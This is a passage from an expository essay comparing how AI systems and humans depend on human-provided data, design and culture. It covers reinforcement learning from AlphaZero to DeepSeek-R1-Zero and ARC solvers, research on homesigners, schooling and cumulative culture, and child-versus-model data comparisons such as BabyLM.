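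Marcus concluded that AI needs more built-in structure. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he describes a pattern over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first, but progress levels off and a more general method that uses much more computation overtakes the system. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, for example, entries that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did more computation. He describes similar outcomes in chess, Go and computer vision.

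His explanation is mainly economic. The cost of computation keeps falling exponentially. A researcher who treats the available computing power as fixed has little choice but to build more knowledge into the system, yet within a few years far more power is available. Hand-built knowledge also tends to complicate a system in ways that make the extra power harder to use.

Sutton and Marcus disagree less about the facts than about what to do next. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation, so he would accept building in AlphaZero's tree search. He also grants that modern vision networks keep convolution. He opposes building in what people have already discovered, such as good Go openings, rather than a way of making discoveries. His essay is a page or two of history without measurements, and all his examples are cases in which computation won.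 He focuses on the long run and says little about what works when data or computing power is scarce.

Language models only partly fit the "bitter lesson", since they use enormous amounts of computation to learn from things people wrote. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that the models' generality came from human data. Earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered games and other simulated tasks with precise rewards, but their success did not extend to open-ended problems. Models trained on human text could do a far wider range of things, but lacked AlphaZero's ability to discover knowledge for itself.

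Silver and Sutton want to recover that ability by having agents learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions. They object in particular to rewards based on a person's judgement of an action before its consequences are known. An expert who marks a cake recipe by reading it can't reward a good idea they fail to appreciate, but someone who eats the cake can report how it tasted. Their main evidence is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as inspired by AlphaZero. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people, generated about 100 million more by trial and error in a proof checker, and later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

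Most of the essay is a forecast, and investors are now funding a test of it. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build a system that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company had a valuation of $5 billion by September 2026.

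### Language models without worked solutions

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried a removal of this kind on a language model and described it in its January 2025 report, *DeepSeek-R1*. The usual way to teach a model to reason was to show it worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning. DeepSeek left the worked solutions out. Its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned in these steps:

1. DeepSeek took a model that had been through pretraining on trillions of tokens, but had no further training as an assistant.
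2. A short prompt told the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer, without telling it how to reason.
3. The model made a group of attempts at the same mathematics or programming problem.
4. A verifier scored each attempt on its final answer and its format.
5. Training made the attempts with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable.

The size of each adjustment depends on (*r* − mean) / standard deviation, where *r* is the attempt's score and the mean and standard deviation come from its group. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

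On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school pupils, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. DeepSeek wrote, in a line that Silver and Sutton quote, "we simply provide it with the right incentives". However, the model's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages. For its main model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a few thousand worked examples back into the training.

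The formula also shows why DeepSeek could not remove pretraining as easily as DeepMind had removed human Go games. If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. A language model without pretraining would almost never reach a right answer. Go doesn't have this difficulty, because somebody wins even when both players move at random. R1-Zero could learn without worked solutions at this stage because pretraining had already taught it to succeed some of the time, and the pretraining text must have included many worked solutions.

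ARC Prize (2025) similarly concluded that reasoning models in general could reliably automate a type of task if the underlying model had enough knowledge of the subject and the task provided feedback that a program could verify.

R1-Zero still used problems that people had collected. Andrew Zhao and colleagues removed those too in *Absolute Zero* (2025). In their system, Absolute Zero Reasoner, one language model both proposes tasks and solves them. Each task involves a short program, an input and an output, and the model has to supply whichever is missing. If the program reverses a list, the model might have to give the output for 1, 2, 3 or find the input that produces 3, 2, 1. In the hardest version, it sees several inputs and outputs and has to write the program. A code executor runs the code to check every answer.

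The system also has to learn which tasks are worth setting. The proposer's reward is zero for a task that the solver always or never gets right. Otherwise, the reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a task solved one time in four gives a reward of 0.75. This pushes the proposer towards tasks that are hard but possible.

Zhao and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model already pretrained on text and code. After further training, its average score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests. Mathematics scores rose more, although all the new training tasks were about code. This is some evidence that the model improved at more than what it practiced, but its pretraining text had covered mathematics too. The researchers also chose the three types of task, the programming language and the formula that defined a worthwhile task. Sutton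 would probably want the model to have more contact with the world. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he considers synthetic data "a big mistake" and thinks the world is vastly more complex than any simulator.

### Less data, more design

Some researchers have gone further and removed pretraining altogether, but only for one kind of puzzle. ARC-AGI-1, the first of the ARC tests, consists of puzzles on small coloured grids. As Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025*, each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, typically three, in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format and harder rules.

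CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, starts with random parameters for every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone. It treats a good rule as a short description. Listing a 20-by-20 grid cell by cell in ten colours takes about 1,330 bits (400 × log₂ 10), while describing it as "the first grid, reflected" takes far fewer. The network generates all the puzzle's grids from a compact code. Gradient descent reduces the combined length of the code and the corrections needed to reproduce the known grids, and the network's output for the missing grid is the answer. With 76,000 parameters and about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card, CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

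This is an impressive result for a system with almost no data, but people who had studied many ARC puzzles built in much of what the network would otherwise have had to learn from examples. Liao and Gu designed it so that rotating, reflecting or recolouring a puzzle makes no difference to how the network works. Their paper, *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), acknowledges that CompressARC, like older, hand-coded puzzle solvers, has heavily engineered components made specifically for ARC.

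Larger networks trained only on ARC puzzles do better. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters, repeatedly revises its draft answer. Chollet and colleagues report that it scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Models of this type get a lot of training out of a small dataset. Following earlier work, *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) makes 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle by rotating, reflecting and recolouring it. It also trains on the solved examples that come with the test puzzles, but not on the test answers. The altered copies build in the human knowledge that these changes usually leave a puzzle's rule intact.

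In September 2026 the technology company Cognizant reported the best result of the three. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters whose training and testing together took a little over four hours on one chip. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, with two attempts at each, and about 17% in ARC-AGI-2. Its designers gave every cell explicit row and column coordinates, added altered copies of the puzzles, and wrote checks that reject answers of the wrong size. They also trained the model to predict four cells ahead rather than one, which alone raised the ARC-AGI-1 score from about 70% to 76%.

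These networks can only solve ARC puzzles. They show that a system does not need trillions of tokens of human text if people know the type of task in advance and design the system around it. But designers cannot do this for tasks they did not foresee. So far, the systems with the widest range of abilities have been those trained on the most human text.

### What no system has done without

In every system above, people wrote the learning rule, designed the network and decided what would count as success. Absolute Zero Reasoner comes closest to setting its own goals, since it invents its tasks, but people wrote the formula that determines which tasks are worth inventing. Silver and Sutton suggest that a future agent could learn its reward from signals such as heart rate or exam results. But in their example, the agent works out which signals to pursue only after a user says "improve my fitness".

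| System | Data from people | Design by people | Goals and evaluation by people | Help while running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 30 million positions from human games | Networks, tree search, Go features | Winning | Rules of Go |
| AlphaGo Zero | **Removed** | Network, tree search, board symmetries | Winning | Rules of Go |
| AlphaZero | **Removed** | Network, tree search; symmetries **removed** | Winning or drawing | Rules of each game |
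| MuZero | **Removed** | Networks, tree search | Winning, or points | Rules **removed** from the search; legal moves in the current position |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Pretraining text; later worked solutions **removed** | Network | Chosen problems with known answers or tests | A short prompt |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | Pretraining text; collected problems **removed** | Network, three types of task | Formula for a worthwhile task; code executor | A short prompt |
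| CompressARC | **Removed**, except the puzzle itself | Network shaped around ARC | Shortest description | None |
| Cognizant's model | General text **removed**; ARC puzzles kept | Coordinates, altered copies | Matching the correct grids | Checks and ranking of answers |
| *Has any of them done without it?* | *Yes, in games* | *No* | *No* | *Yes, on single puzzles* |

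## What human thinking owes to language, schooling and culture

Raising a child without language as an experiment would be unethical, so researchers rely on less direct evidence. They study deaf people who reached adulthood without learning any spoken or signed language, children in regions where many never go to school, and apes that took the same tests as toddlers. People who miss one kind of cultural support usually miss others too, so it is rarely clear which loss mattered. Even so, the evidence shows that several abilities that look like basic parts of human intelligence depend heavily on other people.

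### Knowing that someone else is mistaken

Until the late 1970s Nicaragua had no schools for the deaf, and most deaf children grew up without anyone to sign with. In 1977 the authorities began busing them to a school in Managua. The teachers tried lip-reading and finger-spelled Spanish without success, but the children built a new language out of gestures in the playground. Each new group of students learned this language, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language, from the one before and added to it. The early version had few signs for mental states such as "know" and "think", and the people who grew up with it struggled to pick up later additions.

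Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, compared fewer than 20 signers from the first and second intakes. Each signer chose the ending to a picture story in which a boy puts a toy away and leaves, and someone else moves it. To pick the picture in which the boy looks where he left the toy, the signer must understand that he has a false belief. Most hearing children can do this at about four or five. The first-intake signers, who were adults in their twenties, mostly failed, and the younger signers did much better. Tager-Flusberg (2011), in *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind*, recounts that two years later some of the older signers had learned more mental-state signs, after contact with younger signers. Their false-belief scores had also risen. Pyers and Senghas concluded that even 25 years of social experience could not replace the language.

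Other studies of deaf people had similar results. In *Signposts to Development*, which tested samples of 100 and 39, Woolfe, Want and Siegal found that deaf children who learned to sign late did worse on theory-of-mind tasks than those with signing parents, even after controlling for grammar, spatial ability and self-control. In *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, Morgan and Kegl tested 22 deaf Nicaraguans aged 7 to 39 and found that contact with sign language by the age of ten predicted success. This is consistent with the late improvement that Pyers and Senghas saw, because the signers who improved in their twenties had joined the signing community before they were six.

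Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, studied people with even less language. Homesigners are deaf people who have had no usable contact with a spoken or signed language, and who communicate with hearing relatives through gestures they invented themselves. The researchers tested four adult homesigners, six first-intake signers and eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling. They tricked each participant instead of telling a story. The participant chose the plate with the most cookies and discovered that they were fake, or opened a matchbox to light a candle and found a key. Then a newcomer sat down, and the participant could earn money by predicting the newcomer's choices.

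No homesigner got either prediction right. They expected the newcomer to act on what they themselves now knew, for instance by pairing the matchbox with a padlock. Yet they could all say what a person across the table was looking at. They also did as well as the other groups at recalling what a photograph showed after the scene had changed.

Half of the Spanish speakers failed the cookie prediction too, and five of the eight failed with the matchbox. They had a full language from birth, so language alone is not enough to pass this test, and schooling may also matter. Their failures also weaken the result for the homesigners. If each of the four homesigners had the same even chance with the cookies, all four would still fail one time in sixteen. A larger study in Peru makes chance a less likely explanation. In *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities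 do not*, Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018) tested 35 deaf young people. Nearly all passed the photograph task, but few passed the false-belief task.

*The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports that in language-delayed deaf children, vocabulary and a grasp of sentences like "Tom thinks that it's raining" predicted success even on tasks designed to need almost no words. Misunderstanding what the tester wants may therefore not fully explain why people with little language fail. The philosopher Endre Begby (2023) raises an objection that is harder to answer. In *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects*, he points out that homesigners make sure someone is looking before they gesture, and that they repeat or change a gesture when the other person looks confused. People who could not keep track of what others know would have no reason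 to do this. He thinks psychologists have given too much weight to one laboratory test and too little to everyday behaviour.

He is probably right that the failures don't show a general inability to understand other people. But the tests measure whether someone can predict what a person will do because of a mistaken belief, which is harder than noticing that a listener is lost. The evidence that infants can already make such predictions has not held up well. Some psychologists believe they can, because babies in some experiments seem to look towards the place where a mistaken person will search. But Kulke and colleagues (2018), in *Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?*, repeated four of the best-known tasks and could reproduce only one, which also failed once they removed a flaw in its design.

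### Exact numbers

Several Amazonian peoples have few or no words for exact numbers. Pirahã and Mundurukú adults match large quantities only roughly, which could be because they lack the words or because their way of life gives them little reason to count. Studying homesigners in Nicaragua, deaf people who communicate with gestures they developed themselves, makes it possible to tell these explanations apart, because they live among people who count and they handle money every day themselves.

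Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, tested four homesigners aged 20 to 29. All had jobs and recognised coins and notes, and three of the four did better than chance on every money task, such as judging whether nine 10-unit coins are worth more than a 100-unit note. For comparison, the researchers tested four unschooled hearing Nicaraguans and two deaf users of American Sign Language. In the matching tasks, the experimenter laid out disks or knocked on the participant's fist, and the participant had to produce the same number. In another task, participants saw a card for a second or two and reported how many things were on it.

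| Exactly right with more than three items | Homesigners | Unschooled Spanish speakers | Deaf users of American Sign Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a quantity | 33% | 91% | 94% |
| Reporting a number after a brief glance | 31% | 34% | 50% |

The homesigners were almost always right with up to three items. After a brief glance, when nobody could count, they did about as well as the hearing group. They did much worse than that group only when counting would have helped. With unlimited time to look at the cards, they were exactly right on 44% of the larger sets, and their errors were usually small.

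They did understand that a collection has an exact number. When the experimenter put objects in a box, showed the number on her fingers and then only stirred the contents, they repeated her gesture 97% of the time. When she added or removed objects, they never repeated it, but they lacked a reliable way to find the new number. None lined up the disks one to one, which would have solved the matching task without counting. They sometimes used a finger for each visible object, but did not think to do so for the knocks, where it would have helped most.

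This is among the cleaner results in the field, since the hearing group was also unschooled and the signers were also deaf, but it is still a study of four people. Spaepen and colleagues also leave open which part of language matters. It may be the memorised list of counting words or, more generally, having stable symbols. Tally marks or an abacus might have worked as well.

### A year of school

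Schooling is easier to study than language because governments change the rules about it. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory education from seven years to nine, one area at a time, in a nearly random order. This let researchers compare men's scores on the intelligence test they took before military service at 19. Across more than 100,000 men, each extra year of school added about 3.7 IQ points, as *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* recounts. IQ tests have an average of 100, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

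In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of this kind in a meta-analysis. It covered 142 estimates from 42 data sets and *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* gives the total number of people as over 600,000. Their answer depended on the method:

- Studies of school-entry dates gave 5.23 points per year. They compare children born just before and just after the cut-off, who are almost the same age but a year apart in schooling.
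- Changes in the law, as in Norway, gave 2.06 points.
- Studies that compared people with equal scores on an earlier test, some of whom then stayed longer in education, gave 1.20 points.

The lowest figure may still be too high. Suppose two school leavers both score 110 and only one goes to university. Luck affects every test score, and the one who goes to university is more likely to have scored below her true ability. Her score would tend to rise at the next test even if university taught her nothing. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* corrects for this and gives a smaller estimate of the benefit of higher education.

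School raises IQ scores, which is one of the best-established findings in this area, but it is less clear whether school makes people more intelligent in general. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* used scores from about 1,100 Scots who took tests at 11 and again at about 70. The data best fitted a model in which education improved particular skills rather than the general factor that makes people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* describes ways in which school could also affect reasoning and memory, for example by teaching better strategies. These studies mostly compare nine years of school with eight, or thirteen with twelve, so they cannot show what happens without any schooling.

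### Tests that schools prepare children for

Executive function is the ability to control one's own attention and actions, and many psychologists treat it as a universal part of growing up. In a standard test, a child sorts cards by colour and then has to switch to sorting them by shape. In rich countries, three-year-olds usually keep sorting by colour, while almost all five-year-olds switch.

Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *The cultural construction of "executive function"*, gave this and other standard tests to 283 children and teenagers in four groups. One group was British. Another was Tsimane children in Bolivia, who often did not share a language with their teachers. The other two came from closely related peoples in the Kunene region, on the Namibia-Angola border, and differed in whether they went to school.

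| Group | Number tested | Over-tens who did not switch rules |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 76 | None |
| Kunene, good schools | 70 | 1 of 41 |
| Bolivia, limited schooling | 73 | 6 of 31 |
| Kunene, no school | 64 | 7 of 20 |

In a memory test, children repeated a list of words they had just heard. More than a third of the British children recalled more than four words, although they were the youngest group on average. Only 7 of the 207 children in the other three groups did so. The researchers suspect that four is roughly the limit for anyone who has not learned techniques such as silent rehearsal. When asked to repeat the words backwards, all the British children and 91% of the schooled Kunene children could reverse at least two. Far fewer children in the other two groups could, despite up to four rounds of instructions with examples.

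Kroupin and colleagues think it would be absurd to conclude that a third of the unschooled over-tens had less self-control than a British five-year-old, because ten-year-olds in rural Kunene look after livestock and younger siblings. They imagine a psychologist from the Himba, one of the Kunene peoples, who tests children in Boston by giving each of them a herd to take out for the day, and finds that they do very badly. Sorting cards by arbitrary rules is also a skill, and schools happen to demand a lot of it. Adults can lack it too. In an older study of unschooled Kpelle farmers in West Africa, everybody sorted the cards once, but 35% never made a second sort and 84% never made a third, even with unlimited time and explanations.

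The comparison between the two Kunene groups is the most informative part, but the children were not randomly assigned to school, and the researchers say that schooling's causal role is unconfirmed. There is also a good case that the tests measure more than school habits. Niebaum (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Standard EF tasks can still have predictive validity within diverse cultural contexts* and found that scores rose with age even among the children who never went to school. Among the schooled children, higher scorers also tended to do better at mathematics and reading, often even among children with equal years of schooling.

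Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum*, accept that executive function can be both universal and culturally specific. They add that its link with mathematics is to be expected if school subjects and card-sorting both require handling arbitrary rules. The dispute has narrowed quite a lot, since both sides now agree that children in every society learn to control themselves and that the usual tests favour a form of control that school encourages.

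### Apes and two-year-olds

If culture explains much of human ability, people with little exposure to it should look less exceptional. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as tracking a reward hidden under one of several moving cups or choosing the right tool. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or learning a solution by watching.

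On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right and the orangutans 59%. On the social tests, the children got about 74% right and the apes about half that. In one social test, an experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube. The children copied her, while the apes tended to bite the tube or try to pull out the contents. Herrmann and her colleagues argued that humans start out with unusually strong social skills rather than greater intelligence of every kind, and that these skills give them access to what the people around them know.

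The experiment's social tests may have favored the children, because humans ran them and the children had a parent beside them. More importantly, a child of two and a half has already had thousands of hours of talk and shared attention, so the children's social advantage could be partly learned. Herrmann's group took the similar scores on the physical tests as a sign that young children still have the physical understanding of the ancestor they share with chimpanzees, but two species can score similarly without inheriting the ability from a common ancestor. Ravens did about as well as great apes on a similar set of tests, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*.

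### Building on what others found

Cumulative culture means knowledge and technique that improve over generations beyond what one person could invent. In *Identification of the social and cognitive processes underlying human cumulative culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) studied what makes it possible by giving groups of capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and nursery-school children a puzzle box that opened in three stages. Each stage built on the one before and gave a better reward.

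After 30 hours, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage, and after 53 hours no capuchin had. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children showed each other what to do, copied each other and gave away some of their rewards, and those who received the most help of this kind got furthest. The chimpanzees and capuchins did almost none of this. Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity were crucial.

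However, they had not checked whether a child could open the box alone. In *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) gave the box to children without any social support, and some reached the final stage. The box still shows children building on one another's discoveries, but Reindl and colleagues argue that it does not measure cumulative culture if that requires a result no individual could have reached. Young children may not be very good at cumulative culture in this stricter sense. In *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, Reindl and Tennie (2018) had children build towers in chains, each learning from the one before, and the towers did not improve along the chain.

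The claim that apes lack cumulative culture altogether has weakened too. The primatologist Victoria Horner warned at the time, in Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, that the data did not support such a strong conclusion. In 2024 van Leeuwen and colleagues reported an experiment with 66 chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary. None of them worked out how to use a difficult food dispenser in three months, but after the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned from watching. So chimpanzees can learn a skill that they do not invent themselves. But nobody has found them making a long series of improvements like the one that led from floating logs to canoes.

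### Improvement without understanding

In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the common assumption that tools get better because their makers understand them better. Students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a short track by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. Two things affect the wheel's speed. Weights near the centre make it easier to turn, and a heavier top at the start gives it a push.

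Each student had five tries and passed the last two arrangements, with their speeds, to the next student in a chain of five. Over 14 chains, the average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour to about 146, out of a possible maximum of about 155. The researchers also showed each student pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster. Students at the end of the chains were no better at this than students at the beginning. In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but the wheels improved no faster. Most theories covered only one of the two factors, and the students who inherited them explored less and tended to miss the other.

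*Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, a partial replication published by François Osiurak and colleagues in 2021, reproduced only part of this result. The wheel again improved along the chains of students, but so did the students' understanding. A wheel with four weights on four spokes also allows a very small range of designs, so people can get close to the best one by tinkering and copying the best result so far. A bow or a boat can go wrong in far more ways. Together, the two experiments show that understanding can lag behind improvement, but not that understanding contributes nothing.

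Some cultural practices protect people from harms that an individual would struggle to detect. In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan people in the Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but the remaining poison does its damage over years. A clever cook who tested each step would therefore conclude that most of the work was pointless. After Portuguese traders took the plant to Africa without the procedure, chronic cyanide poisoning became a lasting problem there.

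### Four accounts of what culture does

Most researchers agree that humans depend on culture to an unusual degree, but they disagree about what people must inherit biologically before they can learn from it.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who took part in the ape study, thinks evolution gave humans a special set of social abilities. Babies point things out just to share them, and young children can treat a task as something that "we" are doing. He argues that these abilities mature early in every normal environment and make teaching and faithful copying possible. He compares the resulting cultural progress to a ratchet, which moves forward but not back.

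Henrich emphasizes accumulated knowledge more than the individual mind that learns it. People copy those who are successful or respected, often without knowing why a practice works, and useful variations survive. A large, well-connected population then works like a collective brain that is much cleverer than any of its members. Culture also changed human genes, because when there was more to learn, natural selection favored people who were good at learning. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* models this idea formally, with brains evolving to be larger because larger brains can store and use more of what others know.

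In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that children learn from other people even the tools for doing so, including imitation and the ability to think about beliefs. She compares these tools to reading. Literate adults have brain circuits specialised for print, but writing is too recent for those circuits to have evolved for it. She thinks genes contribute less dramatic things, such as babies' interest in faces and voices, greater tolerance of company and a more powerful version of the learning that other animals have. *Socio-cultural brain reprogramming* adopts her term "cognitive gadgets" and applies it to language, empathy and emotions too.

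The false-belief results from Nicaragua fit Heyes's account better than the view that the ability matures by itself. Evidence on newborn imitation also fits Heyes better. In 2016 Oostenbroek and colleagues followed 106 babies over their first nine weeks and found no sign that they copied anything, although textbooks had reported for decades that babies a few days old copy an adult who sticks out their tongue. Homesigners' careful attention to their listeners fits Tomasello better, because it develops with very little of the conversation that Heyes's account seems to require. Researchers also still disagree about how babies come to learn from adults. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* contrasts theories in which infants have an inborn sensitivity to teaching signals, such as direct gaze, with theories that build on abilities found in other apes.

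Steven Pinker objects that somebody has to come up with the ideas that culture passes on. In *The cognitive niche* (2010), he argues that humans evolved to outwit plants and animals by working out causes and effects and planning around them. Language and cooperation evolved alongside this reasoning, and each made the others more valuable. A good idea about how to build a trap is worth more to someone who can trade it for another idea. On this view, creatures that reason, talk and cooperate naturally produce culture. His later book *Rationality* begins with San hunters in the Kalahari, who infer from tracks what kind of animal passed, when, and how tired it was. They argue about the evidence, and a young hunter may contradict an older one.

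Pinker is surely right that copying alone cannot explain culture. In the wheel experiment, each student had to choose what to try next, and relied on a theory to do so, even if it was a poor one. But San trackers also inherit a great deal of knowledge about animals. Neither Pinker nor Henrich denies that reasoning and inheritance are both necessary. They differ mainly about how much of a typical improvement comes from insight, and nobody has a good measure of that for real technologies. Both sides can find supporting examples, such as manioc for Henrich and San tracking for Pinker.

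### What children bring with them

Some abilities appear so early that culture can hardly have supplied them. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls these core knowledge, meaning basic expectations about objects, agents, number and space. Other animals share many of them. Much of the evidence comes from how long babies look at things. For example, they look longer when one solid object seems to pass through another, as if they had expected it to stop.

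Newborns appear to have a sense of number before they have had time to learn from anyone. In the experiment described in *Newborn infants perceive abstract numbers* (2009), babies heard sequences with a fixed number of sounds, such as 4 or 12, and then saw pictures with the same or a different number of objects. They looked longer at the pictures that matched, and number was the only obvious thing the sounds and pictures had in common. This sense of number is rough, however, and newborns can distinguish two quantities only when the difference is large.

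Some claims about infants have held up less well. An influential experiment had suggested that babies prefer a puppet that helps another puppet to one that hinders it. In 2024, a collaboration of 37 laboratories reported that 567 babies chose the helper 49% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. This weakens the evidence for an inborn moral sense, but it does not affect the evidence on objects and number, which comes from different experiments.

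Core knowledge fits the homesigners' results closely. According to Spelke, the leading defender of inborn knowledge, infants can keep track of up to three or four individual objects exactly and can estimate larger quantities. The adult homesigners could do both but not much more. In *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number* (2017), Spelke gives language an essential role, suggesting that children arrive at the counting numbers by combining inborn systems while they learn a natural language. She rejects the proposals that evolution supplied these numbers ready-made and that they are purely an achievement of cultural history.

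The other main evidence on this side comes from homesigners, deaf people who grew up without a language they could use and made up their own gestures to communicate. Their gestures go well beyond mime. *Creating a communication system from scratch* describes how children combine pointing gestures with gestures for actions, and adult homesigners mark something like the subject of a sentence. *From iconic handshapes to grammatical contrasts* follows one Nicaraguan boy, Julio, from the age of seven to twelve. For events in which somebody acted on an object, 82% of the time he used a hand shape that showed how the object is held. For events without an actor, he did so only about half the time. Nobody had taught him this contrast, which established sign languages make more regularly.

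These children get some input from their parents, who gesture as all hearing people do, but the parents do not use the children's system among themselves and do not fully share it. Children therefore seem to bring a strong tendency to communicate in a structured way. However, no known homesigner has produced a full language alone. Nicaraguan Sign Language needed a community of children, and then younger children who learned from them.

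### Failing, weaker or present anyway

On this evidence, two abilities largely fail without cultural input. Adults without a conventional language do not reliably produce exact numbers above three or four, and in the samples tested so far they rarely predict what someone with a false belief will do. The evidence is stronger for number because the comparison groups rule out more alternative explanations. Practical knowledge such as the manioc procedure also depends on cultural input, because a single person would be very unlikely to work it out in one lifetime.

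Lack of schooling mostly makes abilities weaker or slower to appear. Most of the unschooled Kunene children over ten switched rules in the card test, and missing a year of school lowers IQ scores by a few points. Reversing a list of words may be an exception, since many children without good schooling could not do it at all.

People develop an approximate sense of number, an understanding of what another person can see, a drive to communicate and some grammatical structure even without learning them from others. This is a substantial starting point that covers a variety of situations, but it does not include arithmetic, and nobody has shown that one person alone could develop arithmetic from it.

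People may need language to acquire an ability but not to use it afterwards. Some adults have lost so much grammar after a stroke that they cannot tell "Kate kissed John" from "Kate was kissed by John", yet they still pass false-belief tests. They no longer need the grammar that helped them develop this ability. Adults do still need language to judge exact numbers. When English-speaking adults have to repeat speech aloud while judging quantities, which keeps them from counting in their heads, they estimate and make the same kinds of error as the Pirahã.

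## How children and language models learn from others

Children depend on other people for language, exact numbers and much else, and language models depend on text that people wrote. But children and models differ in how much they take in, what form it comes in, what they do to get it and what they add to it.

### Words heard and tokens read

Nobody has recorded everything a child hears, so *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) extrapolates from samples. Children hear roughly 100,000 to a million words a month, depending on how much speech surrounds them. Reading two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year. The table compares the cumulative totals at these rates with the 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI gives as a minimum for GPT-6 Astra.

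| Person | Words so far | Tokens read by GPT-6 Astra for each word |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, little speech | 6 million | 1.7 million |
| Five-year-old, much speech | 60 million | 170,000 |
| 20-year-old, little speech, no reading | 24 million | 420,000 |
| 20-year-old, much speech and many books | 400 million | 25,000 |

A token is often only part of a word, so these ratios are somewhat too high. Even at two tokens per word, the model was trained on more than 12,000 times as many words as the well-read 20-year-old has read. Frank, who mentions training sets of up to 3.6 trillion tokens, put the gap at three to five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The gap is now four to six orders of magnitude. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* estimates that a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At a million words a month, 10 trillion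 words would take more than 800,000 years.

These numbers make models look like terrible learners, which is partly unfair. GPT-6 Astra used all that text to learn English, dozens of other languages, programming, medicine and law, and no 20-year-old has learned all of these. A fairer comparison trains a model on only as many words as a child encounters and tests what it learns.

### Language models on a child's ration

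Entrants in BabyLM, a yearly competition held since 2023, train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 100-million-word collection the organisers supplied that year included 29 million words from transcripts of conversations with children, 26 million from children's stories and 20 million from film subtitles. BabyLM (2026) lets competitors go through their text up to ten times, whereas a child hears most sentences only once.

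The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the best results across several years. The top model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults score nearly 90%, and the majority vote of a group of adults scores 96%.

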